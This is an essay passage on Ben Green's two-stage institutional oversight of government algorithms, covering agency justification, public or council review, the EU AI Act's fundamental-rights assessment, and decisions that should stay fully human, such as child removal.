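
Green proposes institutional oversight, a two-stage process that moves the main check to before an agency adopts a system.

In the first stage, the agency must justify the system in writing. The agency asks whether the use would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was, then how much discretion the decision needs and how much the algorithm can be trusted. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if tests on the task show that it is accurate and fair, if its outcome can be measured properly, and if outsiders can examine its code, training data and development. The higher the stakes, the stronger this evidence must be.

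An agency that relies on people to oversee the system must also show that they can do so. Green suggests experiments with members of the public first, because these are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will do the work. If the evidence does not show that the algorithm improves their decisions, the agency should not give it to them. After adoption, the agency keeps monitoring, for instance by checking whether overrides differ by race.

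In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can reject the system. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on the purpose and effects of any surveillance technology they want to use. The City Council discusses the report at a public meeting, then approves or refuses the request.

Institutional oversight suits systems that will seriously affect many people, such as a model that selects benefit claimants for fraud checks. It covers the system's decision rule as well as individual cases, while a caseworker can review only the cases. It would also make it harder for an agency's leaders to blame the caseworker later for missed errors, because they would have signed a statement that she could catch them.

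The main objection to Green's proposal is that an elected body can approve a bad system. The Dutch parliament passed the childcare allowance law without a hardship clause, and a public vote might have approved the tax office's model too. Small or unpopular groups have the most to fear from such a vote. Green describes meaningful public participation as an unsolved problem. His proposal therefore needs courts and regulators that can stop a system after a majority has approved it.

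A private bank has no city council to ask, and the nearest equivalent in EU law is Article 27 of the AI Act. DLA Piper explains that it requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must describe the human oversight, which is much less than Green asks for, because a bank can describe a review process in detail without having tested whether it catches errors.

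### Not automating

Some uses of AI are unacceptable even with human oversight. Green cites scholars and campaigners who want to ban police use of facial recognition and predictive policing because they consider these uses unjust even when they are accurate. The EDPS says that organisations should reject emotion recognition in recruitment instead of relying on a person to reduce its risks.

Green also recommends leaving a decision entirely to people when it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is not trustworthy. Removing a child from her parents is a plausible example. Officials must weigh conflicting aims, the family cannot get the lost months back, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the child had stayed. An audit would have no correct answer to compare with the decision.

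The strongest objection to keeping software out of decisions is that people make serious mistakes too, and refusing a good tool can hurt someone. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. A county that banned all risk scores on principle would have missed the fall in children's injuries that Grimon and Mills found.

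This result fits Green's scheme. Where a decision needs discretion but the algorithm is trustworthy, he would leave the decision to people and let them use the algorithm as far as rigorous research shows that it helps. The trial by Grimon and Mills is this kind of research, and it supports giving social workers the score but not making the decision from the score alone.
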